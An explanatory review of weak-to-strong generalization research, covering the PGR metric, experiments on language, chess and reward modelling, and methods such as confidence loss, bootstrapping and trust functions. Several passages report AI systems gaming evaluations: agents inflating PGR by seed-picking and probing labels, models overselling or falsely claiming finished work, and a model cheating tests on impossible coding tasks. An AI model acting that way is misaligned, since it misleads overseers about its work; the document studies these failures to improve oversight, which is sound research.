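# When weak supervisors fail strong students: the task features that predict failure, and the evidence for them

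## What does it mean for a weak supervisor to fail a strong student?

In weak supervision of a strong model, the person or model that trains or checks an AI system is worse at the task than the system is. The supervisor provides labels, ratings or judgements, and the student is the model that learns from them or has its work judged. "Weak" and "strong" compare the two on a particular task, so a doctor can be a weak supervisor for code but a good one for medical advice.

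Suppose a shop owner who cannot program asks a language model for software that keeps track of stock. The model writes two versions, the owner picks the one that seems better, and training shifts the model towards that choice. This is repeated thousands of times. The owner can see whether the screen looks right and whether the totals add up for a few sample orders, but not whether the program will lose records when two people save at once. The ceiling is the performance the same model would have reached if an expert programmer had made every choice correctly. The owner, who is the weak supervisor, has failed the model, which is the strong student, if training on the owner's choices leaves it below that ceiling.

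Developers steer AI assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which reinforces the outputs that human raters score highly. This works well when raters can tell good behaviour from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Human raters could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. Training would still reinforce the outputs they scored highly.

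### Measuring the shortfall

Burns and colleagues compare three scores on the same test: the supervisor's, the student's after training on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling, which they obtain by training the same strong model on correct labels. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

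With a supervisor accuracy of 60%, a student accuracy of 75% and a ceiling of 90%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means training on weak labels worked as well as training on correct ones.

Two students can both score 0.5 and make very different mistakes. Suppose a supervisor and a student each judge whether 100 programs work, and the supervisor gets 40 wrong and the student 25. A student that copies the supervisor might make all 25 of its mistakes on programs the supervisor also misjudged. If the supervisor then reviewed the student's answers, it would agree with all 25 wrong ones and object to 15 right ones. A more independent student might repeat only 10 of the supervisor's mistakes and make 15 new ones. The supervisor would then object to 30 right answers, but it would also catch the 15 new mistakes.

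The supervisor's accuracy is no better a guide to what the student will get wrong. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) study a simplified student, a linear model that learns the supervisor's errors it can represent and filters out the rest. They construct two worlds in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's expected squared error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The worlds differ only in whether the largest component of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent.

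PGR also becomes less precise when the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong ceiling is small, because it divides by that gap. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports a student with a text classification accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 and a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042. The uncertainty in PGR is nearly five times as large, even with a wide gap of about 21 percentage points. With a gap of two points, the same uncertainty in accuracy would shift PGR by 0.45 in either direction.

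PGR can also mislead when the supervisor scores above the ceiling, which can happen if the two models are close in strength. Take a supervisor at 62%, a ceiling of 60% and a student at 58%. The student is worse than both, yet its PGR is (−4)/(−2) = 2, which would normally mean it had beaten the ceiling. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), which pairs models as close as Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, treats the metric as invalid in such cases. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) mostly uses test accuracy instead, because the differences in PGR between its weak models were not informative.

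A developer may well be able to skip the weak supervisor and train the strong model on the few correct labels available, but PGR doesn't account for this option. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a measure that does, the outperforming ratio. It divides the excess error of the strong model trained on the few correct labels by the excess error of the weakly supervised student. A ratio below 1 means that training on the few correct labels gave lower error.

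Even so, PGR has become a target for optimization. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents try to raise it. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, on a pair of models chosen partly for the large gap between them. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding datasets. But the agents also found ways to raise the score without learning from a weak supervisor, such as trying many random seeds and keeping the luckiest, or flipping single answers and using the change in score to work out the correct label. When the researchers tried another of the agents' top methods in Anthropic's production training, the gain was half a point, within the noise. A PGR is best treated as specific to one dataset and one pair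 of models until someone replicates it elsewhere.

### Four kinds of failure

One possible cause of a disappointing score is that the student copied its supervisor's errors. If the shop owner reliably prefers programs with a polished screen, a capable student can learn that preference from the labels. Random errors are less of a worry because they contain no pattern to learn. Burns and colleagues look for copying by counting how often the student and supervisor agree. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right, so agreement above that level suggests the student copied mistakes.

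A student can also perform below its ability without copying anyone in particular. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) calls a model capable of a task if some small or moderate intervention, such as fine-tuning on a modest amount of good data, makes it perform well. It calls the model misaligned on that task if it is capable in this sense but does badly when simply asked. In the paper's example, a large language model has memorised more medical research than any one clinician, but also a great deal of debunked research and uninformed social media posts, and nothing guarantees that its medical advice will draw on the good material.

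A student can also learn to please its supervisor instead of doing the task. If the shop owner tests the program on five sample orders, the student may write a program that handles those five and little else. This differs from copying because the student exploits a gap in the owner's checking, not a mistaken belief about stock-keeping. Ryan Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research) describes AI systems that oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. This is one experienced user's impression, but developers' own tests are consistent with it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default.

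Any of these failures may also go unnoticed, because nobody has the right answers. PGR needs correct labels, both to score the student and to train the ceiling. Burns and colleagues use such labels in their experiment but note that they will not exist for tasks that only superhuman models can solve. Collecting more unlabelled examples does not solve this problem. Li and Cai describe two worlds in which the inputs, the supervisors' predictions and the student's predictions are identical and only the correct answers differ, so no procedure can distinguish the two without correct labels. Yet the student's squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in one world and 3 lower in the other.

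### Eliciting and teaching

The usual reason for expecting a student to do better than the labels it learns from is that training can elicit knowledge or skill the model already has, as well as teach it what it lacks. Burns and colleagues argue that for many tasks, weak labels are only needed for elicitation. They reason that a model that can write complicated code should intuitively also be able to judge whether the code does what the user asked for. Training on the labels then only has to get the model to use that ability, not teach it what working code is.

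A made-up example shows how a student can learn the right concept from poor labels. Suppose the student already has concepts of whether a program works and whether it has a polished screen, and that the two properties are unrelated. A supervisor labels 1,000 programs and gets 60% of them right, with random mistakes. The labels match "works" about 600 times and "polished" about 500 times. Chance typically shifts such counts by only about 16, so "works" is clearly the better fit. A student that settles on it will judge programs as well as its own grasp of working code allows, which may be far better than 60%. But if the supervisor tends to mistake polish for working code, the labels might match "polished" 800 times and "works" still only 600 times. "Polished" is then the better fit, even though the supervisor is as accurate as before. If the student has no concept of working code at all, it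 has to learn one entirely from the labels, along with the supervisor's misconceptions.

Decent evidence supports the view that elicitation explains much of what happens. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points out that weak labels can draw out a strong model's abilities even when researchers freeze its internal representations and train only a simple classifier on top, so the labels cannot have given the model any new features. Fine-tuning the whole model works better still. The proposed explanation is that training makes the right concept more salient, meaning that the model picks it out more readily in its own representations. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses no human labels, yet its method matched or exceeded human supervision on a range of tasks, including the training of a general-purpose assistant, which suggests that models probably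 don't learn much from the human labels.

Weak supervisors may also teach the student something, however. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues divide the student's gain into elicitation of what it already knows and knowledge passed on by the supervisor. To isolate elicitation, they look at test items that the supervisor gets wrong but the strong model gets right after training on correct labels. If the weakly supervised student gets these items right, the knowledge cannot have come from the supervisor.

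Without such a comparison, it is hard to tell whether a training run has elicited an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. Accuracy rises in both cases, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) observes, and the other standard measures don't separate them cleanly either. The training method doesn't settle the question. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), imitating good enough demonstrations can give a model behaviours it would never have produced alone, whereas reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify what was already there. This makes PGR a little harder still to interpret. The ceiling is supposed to represent everything the strong model knows, but it comes from training on correct labels, which may have taught the model something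 new. A low PGR could then be partly due to the weak labels lacking that new information, rather than to a failure to elicit what the model already knew.

### Tasks that are hard to check

The accuracy of weak labels depends on how well the supervisor can judge the work. Bowkis and colleagues, whose paper is mostly about errors that reviewers miss when AI agents do safety research, use two distinctions that are relevant to this. One is a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer, such as when proving a mathematical result or writing code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the output.

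The other distinction divides fuzzy tasks into those that are easy to supervise and those that are hard. Recognising a picture of a bus is easy to supervise because people can judge it without trouble, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it a picture of a bus. Bowkis and colleagues put ordinary writing in the same group, since human raters give a reliable signal about it. On hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed. Working out what a research result implies can be one of these tasks. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves, despite the lack of evidence for it.

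Under this scheme, no crisp task is hard for experts to supervise, because a crisp task is by definition one whose success somebody can verify. But a crisp task can still be hard for a non-expert to supervise. Whether the program loses records is a crisp question, for example, but the shop owner has no way to answer it. Better tools can change this. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on tasks that are easier to check than to do, notes that reading code for correctness is tedious, but that anyone with thorough test cases can check a solution quickly. Whether a task is hard to supervise therefore depends on the supervisor and the tools available. Some writers use "fuzzy" differently. *benchmarking real work*, a 2026 post on measuring AI agents, calls a task fuzzy when it is hard to evaluate, and so doesn't separate fuzziness from difficulty of supervision.

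### How researchers study the problem

Most of the evidence comes from three experimental designs. In a weak-to-strong experiment, a small model labels examples, a larger model trains on those labels, and researchers compare the larger model with its supervisor and its ceiling. In an easy-to-hard experiment, the student trains only on correctly labelled easy problems, and researchers test it on hard ones. In sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues take from a proposal by Ajeya Cotra, non-experts try to get reliable work from a model more capable than they are, and experts check the result only at the end.

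Researchers can use these designs to vary a task and see when supervision fails. Five features are the main candidates for predicting failure. The supervisor's errors may be learnable, like the owner's taste for polished screens. The problems may be harder than any the supervisor can label correctly. The student may have hidden knowledge, which is relevant to the answer but which the supervisor can neither see nor check. The work may be long, so a mistake could be anywhere in a million lines. And the incentives may be adversarial, meaning the student does better by misleading its supervisor than by doing the task.

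## How much of the gap do strong students recover, and on which tasks do they fall short?

Burns and colleagues wanted to study people supervising superhuman models before any such models existed, so they put a small language model in the person's place. Their design became the standard weak-to-strong experiment. They first fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, which made it a passable but limited judge of the task, and then had it label new examples for a larger student. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. (Pretraining is the initial stage, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.)

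The experiments covered three kinds of task. The first used 22 public language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, all converted to yes-or-no questions. The second used chess puzzles, where the model sees the moves of a game so far and has to produce the best next one. The third was reward modelling, which means predicting which of several chatbot replies a human rater preferred. This task is the closest of the three to real practice, because the data came from ChatGPT's training and RLHF trains an assistant to give replies that are predicted to be preferred.

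### Language, chess and human preferences

Students trained with naive fine-tuning, which teaches them to reproduce the supervisor's labels, beat their supervisors in almost every case, but the margin depended heavily on the task.

On the language tasks, PGR was above 0.2 even when a very weak supervisor taught a far larger student. Larger students recovered more of the gap, and for the largest ones PGR was often above 0.5. On chess, PGR fell as the student grew for any given supervisor. It could exceed 0.4 when the two models were close in size, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. On reward modelling, PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student.

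PGR can fall even when larger students do better. In a side experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two more modern vision models. The smaller student reached 60.7% and the larger one 64.2%, but their ceilings were 63.7% and 74.9%, so PGR fell from 0.58 to 0.42. In chess, by contrast, accuracy levelled off as students got larger, so most of their extra ability went unused.

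Some chess students did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. The models had seen many games by fairly strong players during pretraining and could already solve a good number of puzzles. Training on a much weaker player's moves apparently reduced that ability. PGR cannot show this loss because it measures improvement over the supervisor's score, not over the student's own score before fine-tuning.

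The good results on language tasks are also partly due to how little the largest models needed to learn from the weak labels. On seven of these tasks, Burns and colleagues tried putting five correctly labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. For the largest models, this was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks.

### Letting the student disagree

Naive fine-tuning penalises a student for disagreeing with its supervisor even when the student is right. Burns and colleagues tried to reduce this penalty with an auxiliary confidence loss, which mixes the student's own answer into the label it is trained on.

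Take a yes-or-no question $x$. The supervisor gives "yes" a probability of $f_w(x)$ and the student gives it $f(x)$. The method first rounds the student's probability to a firm answer, $\hat{f}_t(x)$, which is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The threshold moves with each batch of examples so that exactly half of them count as "yes", because the datasets contain roughly as many "yes" answers as "no" answers. The student then trains towards a blend of the two:

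$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat{f}_t(x)$$

The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. The student therefore learns what the task is from the supervisor early on, then relies more on its own predictions.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2, which rounds to 0. At the start of training the target is 0.7, so the student moves towards "yes". Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.175. That is slightly below the student's 0.2, so training no longer moves the student towards "yes".

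With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning when the student was small, and it helped little or did harm on datasets where larger models score worse even with correct labels. Both exceptions make sense, since the method reinforces the student's existing predictions. Burns and colleagues consider the method's balancing step practical only for questions with a few possible answers, which rules out producing a chess move.

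For chess, bootstrapping replaced one large step between supervisor and student with several small ones, because students learned well from supervisors close to their own size. The smallest model taught a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for the next, and so on through two intermediate models. With this method, the final students kept improving with size instead of levelling off. In preliminary tests, however, bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. This is roughly what one would expect, since a wide gap in size between supervisor and student did not lower PGR on those tasks, so there was little to gain from dividing it up.

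A different method, generative fine-tuning, helped with reward modelling. Before the student saw any weak labels, it was trained to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate replies, without being told which replies people preferred. This was meant to make the relevant concepts more salient. PGR rose by 0.1 to 0.2, even when measured against a ceiling model that had received the same extra training. Also stopping training at the best point raised PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, but finding that point requires correct labels, which the method is not supposed to use. People or stronger models had written some of the replies, so part of the gain may have come from the student learning from the writing itself. Burns and colleagues suggest generative fine-tuning for other tasks but tested it only on reward modelling.

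### What automated research added

Later work has reached much higher scores, at least between small models. In a project that Wen and colleagues published in April 2026, Claude agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences, compared with 0.23 for methods tuned by hand. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The project's three tasks were to judge which of two chat replies is better, whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and whether a program is correct. The tests included material unlike the training data, such as harder programming problems. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

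The score of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so in effect they tuned their methods on the test set. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence, because the agents had developed the methods on chat preferences alone and the researchers allowed only changes to settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues explain that this second method relies heavily on the answers the strong model gives before any training, which were much worse for code than for mathematics.

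Something similar seems to explain the disappointing trial in Anthropic's production training, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The method corrects the supervisor's labels before the student learns from them. It prompts the untrained strong model in several ways to pick the better of two replies, shows the replies in both orders, and records how strongly the model favors each. It then estimates how often the supervisor errs on examples of that kind, and combines the two into a probability that each label is right. Where the supervisor looks unreliable, the strong model's preference counts for most. The student trains on the corrected labels, and its improved answers are used to correct the labels again.

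The method had given a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. On Sonnet 4 it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. The base model's preferences between the production replies were too weak for the method to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to elicit those preferences because they had the model choose A or B in a single token, without reasoning first. That is plausible, but they have not tested it.

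The Sonnet 4 result is also weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97. Anthropic describes the method tried on Sonnet 4 as the agents' most effective one, but the technical account identifies it as the one that scored 0.78. The high scores so far come from small models and yes-or-no judgements. Anthropic still plans further work on production-grade models, though a later project studied other problems, such as small open models that hide their uncertainty.

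### When the supervisor meets unfamiliar data

In the experiments so far, the supervisor usually labeled the same kind of data it had learned from. Human supervisors may have to label unfamiliar data. A radiologist used to one scanner, for instance, can misread images from another. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a supervisor labels data unlike the data it learned from.

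They again used AlexNet to supervise a stronger vision model, but this time on photographs with one of 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, frost or digital noise. On 11 of the 19, the naively trained student was less accurate than its supervisor. With glass blur, for example, one set of supervisors averaged 9.6% accuracy and their students 7.8%, while the same strong model reached 31.8% when trained on correct labels. On uncorrupted photographs, students had recovered well over half of the gap.

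More natural changes also hurt performance. The table shows results for photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, tissue slides from a new hospital, satellite images from other years, and reviews by new Amazon customers. In the last row, the supervisor had learned which replies are helpful and then had to judge which are harmless. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except in that row, where they show how often the model's replies won in comparisons judged by GPT-4o.

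| Task | Supervisor | Naive student | RAVEN student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 43.8 | 46.8 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue slides | 66.9 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images | 26.2 | 25.7 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 68.2 | 68.6 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| Helpful to harmless | 59.8 | 61.4 | 64.0 | 67.0 |

Across the three image tasks, naive students had an average PGR of only 0.02. The confidence loss didn't fix this. On satellite images, the student trained with it scored 24.8%, worse than the naive student, and bootstrapping also left the student just below its supervisor.

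The method in the fourth column, RAVEN, uses several supervisors, because Jeon and colleagues noticed that weak models differ far more from one another on unfamiliar data. The results above use three, which differ only in their random starting point. The student first trains on the examples where all three agree. It then trains on all the examples, using a weighted average of the supervisors' answers as the label. Training adjusts these weights along with the student, increasing the weight of a supervisor whose answers fit what the student has learned so far. In most runs the most accurate supervisor ended up with the largest weight, although the student had no information about which one that was.

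RAVEN did better than the other methods on all these tasks, but its gains on images are small in absolute terms. Average PGR there rose from 0.10 with a plain average of the three supervisors to 0.16 with RAVEN, which the paper reports as a 55% improvement. RAVEN also needs the supervisors' consensus to be mostly correct. If they agree on the same mistakes, the student learns those mistakes first and then gives more weight to whichever supervisor shares them.

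It is also unclear whether unfamiliarity itself does the damage. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56% on ordinary photographs to about 5% on the noisiest ones, so the comparison changes both how familiar the data is and how often the supervisor is right. The text results suggest the effect varies. Naive students had a PGR of 0.22 when their supervisors had learned to judge helpfulness and then labelled harmlessness, compared with 0.23 when the supervisors had learned about harmlessness from the start. But students in the first group had three times as much training data, which may have hidden some of the harm.

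### Learning which labels to trust

A developer who suspects that many weak labels are wrong could also keep only the labels the supervisor is most confident about. Burns and colleagues found that this helped only when the labels were very poor, with around 60% correct, and stopped helping when 70% to 80% were correct.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network, the trust function, to predict whether a supervisor's answer is correct. Its input is the supervisor's last hidden state, where a hidden state is the long list of numbers a language model computes at each step as it writes. The trust function needs correct labels to learn from, but these can come from another dataset. It then scores the supervisor's answers on the new data, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring ones.

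In one test, OLMo2-1B, a model with one billion parameters, supervised a 13-billion-parameter model on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The supervisor got 43.1% right, and the student got 73.8% right before training. Training on randomly chosen weak labels raised the student's score to 74.7%, compared with 80.9% for trusted labels and 81.2% for correct labels.

These results also show that PGR can overstate how much weak labels help. The randomly chosen labels barely improved the student, yet their PGR is (74.7 − 43.1)/(81.2 − 43.1) = 0.83. Even the untrained student would have scored 0.81. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure the share of the improvement from training on correct labels that the weak labels also achieve. That share was 12% for the randomly chosen labels and 96% for the trusted labels. When a very weak supervisor trains a very capable student, a high PGR should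 always be checked against how well the student would have done untrained.

Filtering labels with the trust function mattered less in mathematics, where most of the gain came without it. A supervisor that solved 4.3% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, supplied the answers used to train a larger model by reinforcement learning. The student's accuracy rose from 18.9% to 26.0% with randomly chosen weak labels, 26.6% with trusted ones and 27.4% with correct ones.

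In chess, a supervisor that solved 6.9% of puzzles taught a model with 14 billion parameters to solve 44.1%, using only labels selected by a trust function. The same model solved only 39.9% after training on an equal number of randomly selected puzzles with correct labels. When the researchers kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the correct ones, the student solved 43.6%, so the choice of puzzles must account for most of the advantage. The trust function tends to select easy puzzles, which explains much of the gain for the smallest students but not for this one. Evidently, a student trained on a weak supervisor's labels can outperform one trained on correct labels if its examples are better chosen.

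Combining the filter with bootstrapping helped further. When progressively larger Qwen models each taught the next with trusted labels, the largest reached 48.2%. Without the filter, it reached 39.1%, one point more than when the smallest model taught it directly. Students still fall short in chess, however. In the OLMo2 family, the largest student reached 41.5% with trusted labels and 54.5% with correct ones.

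A trust function transfers between datasets with the same question format, but it works less well when the format changes, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. To train one, a developer therefore needs correct labels for a fairly similar task. That may be realistic when easier problems of the same kind are available, but it is impossible when nobody can correctly label anything comparable.

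### Which differences between tasks matter

In these experiments, students seem to do best when they already lean clearly toward the right answer. The largest models could do many of the language tasks after seeing five examples. One of the automated methods failed on code, where the student's initial answers were poor, and another failed on Sonnet 4, whose preferences were weak. The confidence loss also depends on the student's own answers being mostly right.

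This fits the salience explanation, for which Burns and colleagues offer further evidence. They used correct labels to train a simple classifier on a strong model's internal representations, and it averaged 72% accuracy on a selection of language tasks. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the classifier on correct ones, the classifier reached 78%, so the flawed labels had made the correct concept easier to read from the model's representations.

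Still, salience is a limited explanation, because researchers mostly infer that a concept is salient from how easy it was to elicit. Burns and colleagues themselves ask for a good definition. Without an independent measure of salience, researchers can't predict whether a new task will behave like the language datasets or like reward modelling. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* derives weak-to-strong generalization mathematically for small two-layer networks. This shows that the effect can arise from ordinary training, but not that it explains the differences between these tasks.

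Widening the gap between supervisor and student lowered PGR in chess, made little difference in reward modelling, and was associated with higher PGR on language tasks. It is unclear why chess differs. Chess requires the model to produce a move instead of answering yes or no, and it may depend more on calculation than on knowledge, but the experiments don't vary these features separately.

Reward modelling is the most important case to explain, and Burns and colleagues list its poor results among their open questions. The subjectivity of human preferences is unlikely to fully explain why students struggle to learn them from flawed labels. In tests by Wen and colleagues, most hand-tuned methods scored about as badly on mathematics and code, where answers are simply right or wrong, as on chat preferences. The comparison is loose, because Wen and colleagues used different models and deliberately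 made their testbeds difficult.

Pretraining could also limit how much a student recovers. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified setting that a student can surpass its supervisor if pretraining has already brought it close enough to a good solution. Training on weak labels then improves the student until the supervisor's bias stops further progress. They confirm this pattern in simulations. If it holds for large language models, recovery will depend on the supervisor's errors as well as on what the student learned in pretraining. Burns and colleagues have early evidence that the errors matter, since students did better when their supervisor's errors were harder to imitate.

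## When does the student copy its supervisor's mistakes?

Suppose a supervisor labels 10,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 8,000 right. If its 2,000 errors are random, about 80% of the labels are right in any large group of questions. The rule that fits the labels best is then the true one, and a student with enough data can learn it and score close to 100%. If the errors are instead all on the longest 2,000 questions, the true rule still matches 8,000 labels, but a rule that gives the right answer to short questions and the wrong answer to long ones matches all 10,000. A student that learns this second rule will score 80% on new questions, the same as its supervisor, so its PGR is 0.

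More labels help when the supervisor's errors are random, because the errors average out, but when the errors fall on long questions, more labels only strengthen the evidence for the wrong rule. A real student might still not learn that rule, either because it already tends to favor the right answers or because it doesn't detect question length.

### Same accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues tested both kinds of error on SciQ, a dataset of science questions. They trained linear classifiers on one language model's internal representations of the questions. The supervisor could use only some of the features in these representations, while the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce every mistake the supervisor made. The student hardly improved on its supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor far more often than the supervisor was right. The researchers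 then trained the student on correct labels, with enough flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. This time the student scored well above the accuracy of its labels.

They also mixed the two kinds of error by adding random noise to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the noise was added, so training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. Human labels probably resemble this mixture, since raters make careless slips but also have consistent biases.

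Burns and colleagues also compared six equally accurate sets of labels for each dataset. One came from an actual weak model. For the other five, they flipped correct labels either at random or on one type of question: the longest, the shortest, those where the ceiling model was least confident, or those where it was most confidently right. PGR varied widely across the six sets. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. With the weak model's errors, they usually improved for a while and then began to copy the errors. They began copying much sooner when the errors were on the longest questions.

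In the most extreme test, each question came with a sentence that gave the weak supervisor's verdict and asked what the student thought, so the student could match every label by repeating the verdict. Average PGR fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. With the confidence loss, which rewards a student for keeping to its own answers, PGR fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although the method still recovered some of the gap on several tasks. The labels were as accurate as before and the students as capable, so the only difference was how easily a student could predict what its supervisor would say. The same ease of prediction is behind the worry about a "human simulator", a model that learns to predict a person's judgement instead of the truth.

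All these students had learned something about the right answers in pretraining. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) instead trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 50%. An 86-million-parameter model gave it 59% when the errors were random, but 49% when they followed one consistent false rule, which is about what the frequencies alone would produce. On new problems, the models trained with random errors got 52.8% right, and those trained with the false rule got 35.5%.

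Larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, showed a similar pattern. When the wrong solutions were unpredictable, the correct one got 55% to 57% of the probability. When a single digit in the problem determined which wrong solution appeared, the correct one's share fell to between 43% and 45%. The correct solution was still more probable than the wrong one selected by the digit, and Krestnikov notes that the lower share may partly reflect the models' lower confidence in their arithmetic. In one exception, models slightly favoured the truth over a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem. Even so, training alone seems to offer little protection against consistent errors. A student that resists them probably does so because of what it learned in pretraining.

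### Copying over the course of training

A student can start copying its supervisor's mistakes early in training. When Burns and colleagues trained a student on reward-modelling labels from a much weaker supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before the end of the first epoch (one pass through the training data). The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it must have been learning the general pattern of its supervisor's errors rather than memorising individual labels.

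On language tasks, stopping training at the best point would have raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels, which requires no correct labels, captured only about a third of that gain, presumably because a student that copies its supervisor's errors also matches the weak labels well.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with the supervisor's wrong answers less often than smaller students did, even though larger students have more capacity to imitate and training pushed all of them to reproduce the supervisor's labels. This is consistent with the fall in accuracy during training, because a large student can copy fewer mistakes than a small one and still copy more at the end of training than it did when it was most accurate.

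In these results, students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes when the capability gap was wider. This is encouraging because the gap between human supervisors and AI systems will presumably widen. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited. A small model's mistakes may come from quirks that don't match anything a larger model has learned.

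Human mistakes are different because large models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and future ones will probably have detailed representations of how people judge things, including where they tend to go wrong. Predicting a rater's verdict could then be as easy for the student as working out the right answer, and the experiment with the verdict in the prompt shows how badly a student can do when the verdict is easy to predict. A student could also learn its supervisor's quirks if it had much more fine-tuning data. The trend is therefore only weak evidence that superhuman models will ignore human errors.

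### Errors that follow a misleading cue

Supervisors often make systematic errors because they rely on a shortcut. In Waterbirds, an image dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. The exceptions make up 5% of the original training set. A supervisor trained on these images may classify a bird partly by its background, and will then tend to mislabel the exceptions.

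Liu, Dong and Lei (2025; *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*) studied this problem on four image datasets with several pairs of vision models. When exceptions were as rare in the student's images as in the supervisor's training data, students beat their supervisors on average on all four datasets. The gain shrank as exceptions became more common in the student's images, up to half. This is surprising because balanced data is a standard remedy for shortcuts. The likely reason is that the supervisor often mislabels exceptions, so a balanced set contains more of its mistakes. When the supervisor had also learned from balanced data, more exceptions in the student's data helped.

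Giving the student more varied data may therefore make matters worse, unless the supervisor can handle that variety too. Liu and colleagues added a second round of training that used only the examples the student was most confident about and penalised disagreement with their labels less heavily. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. When the supervisor was biased and the student's data balanced, the confident examples included fewer exceptions, so part of the improvement probably came from removing the images the supervisor was most likely to mislabel.

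### When supervisor and student err alike

A student may also share its supervisor's mistakes before any training. The labels then reinforce errors the student would have made anyway, and its own knowledge cannot correct them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures this overlap with a score called CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

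$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two models of the same accuracy whose errors are unrelated. If two models each answer 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, the score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, and each model gets wrong 55% of the questions the other gets wrong, compared with 10% by chance. The full measure also accounts for each model's confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

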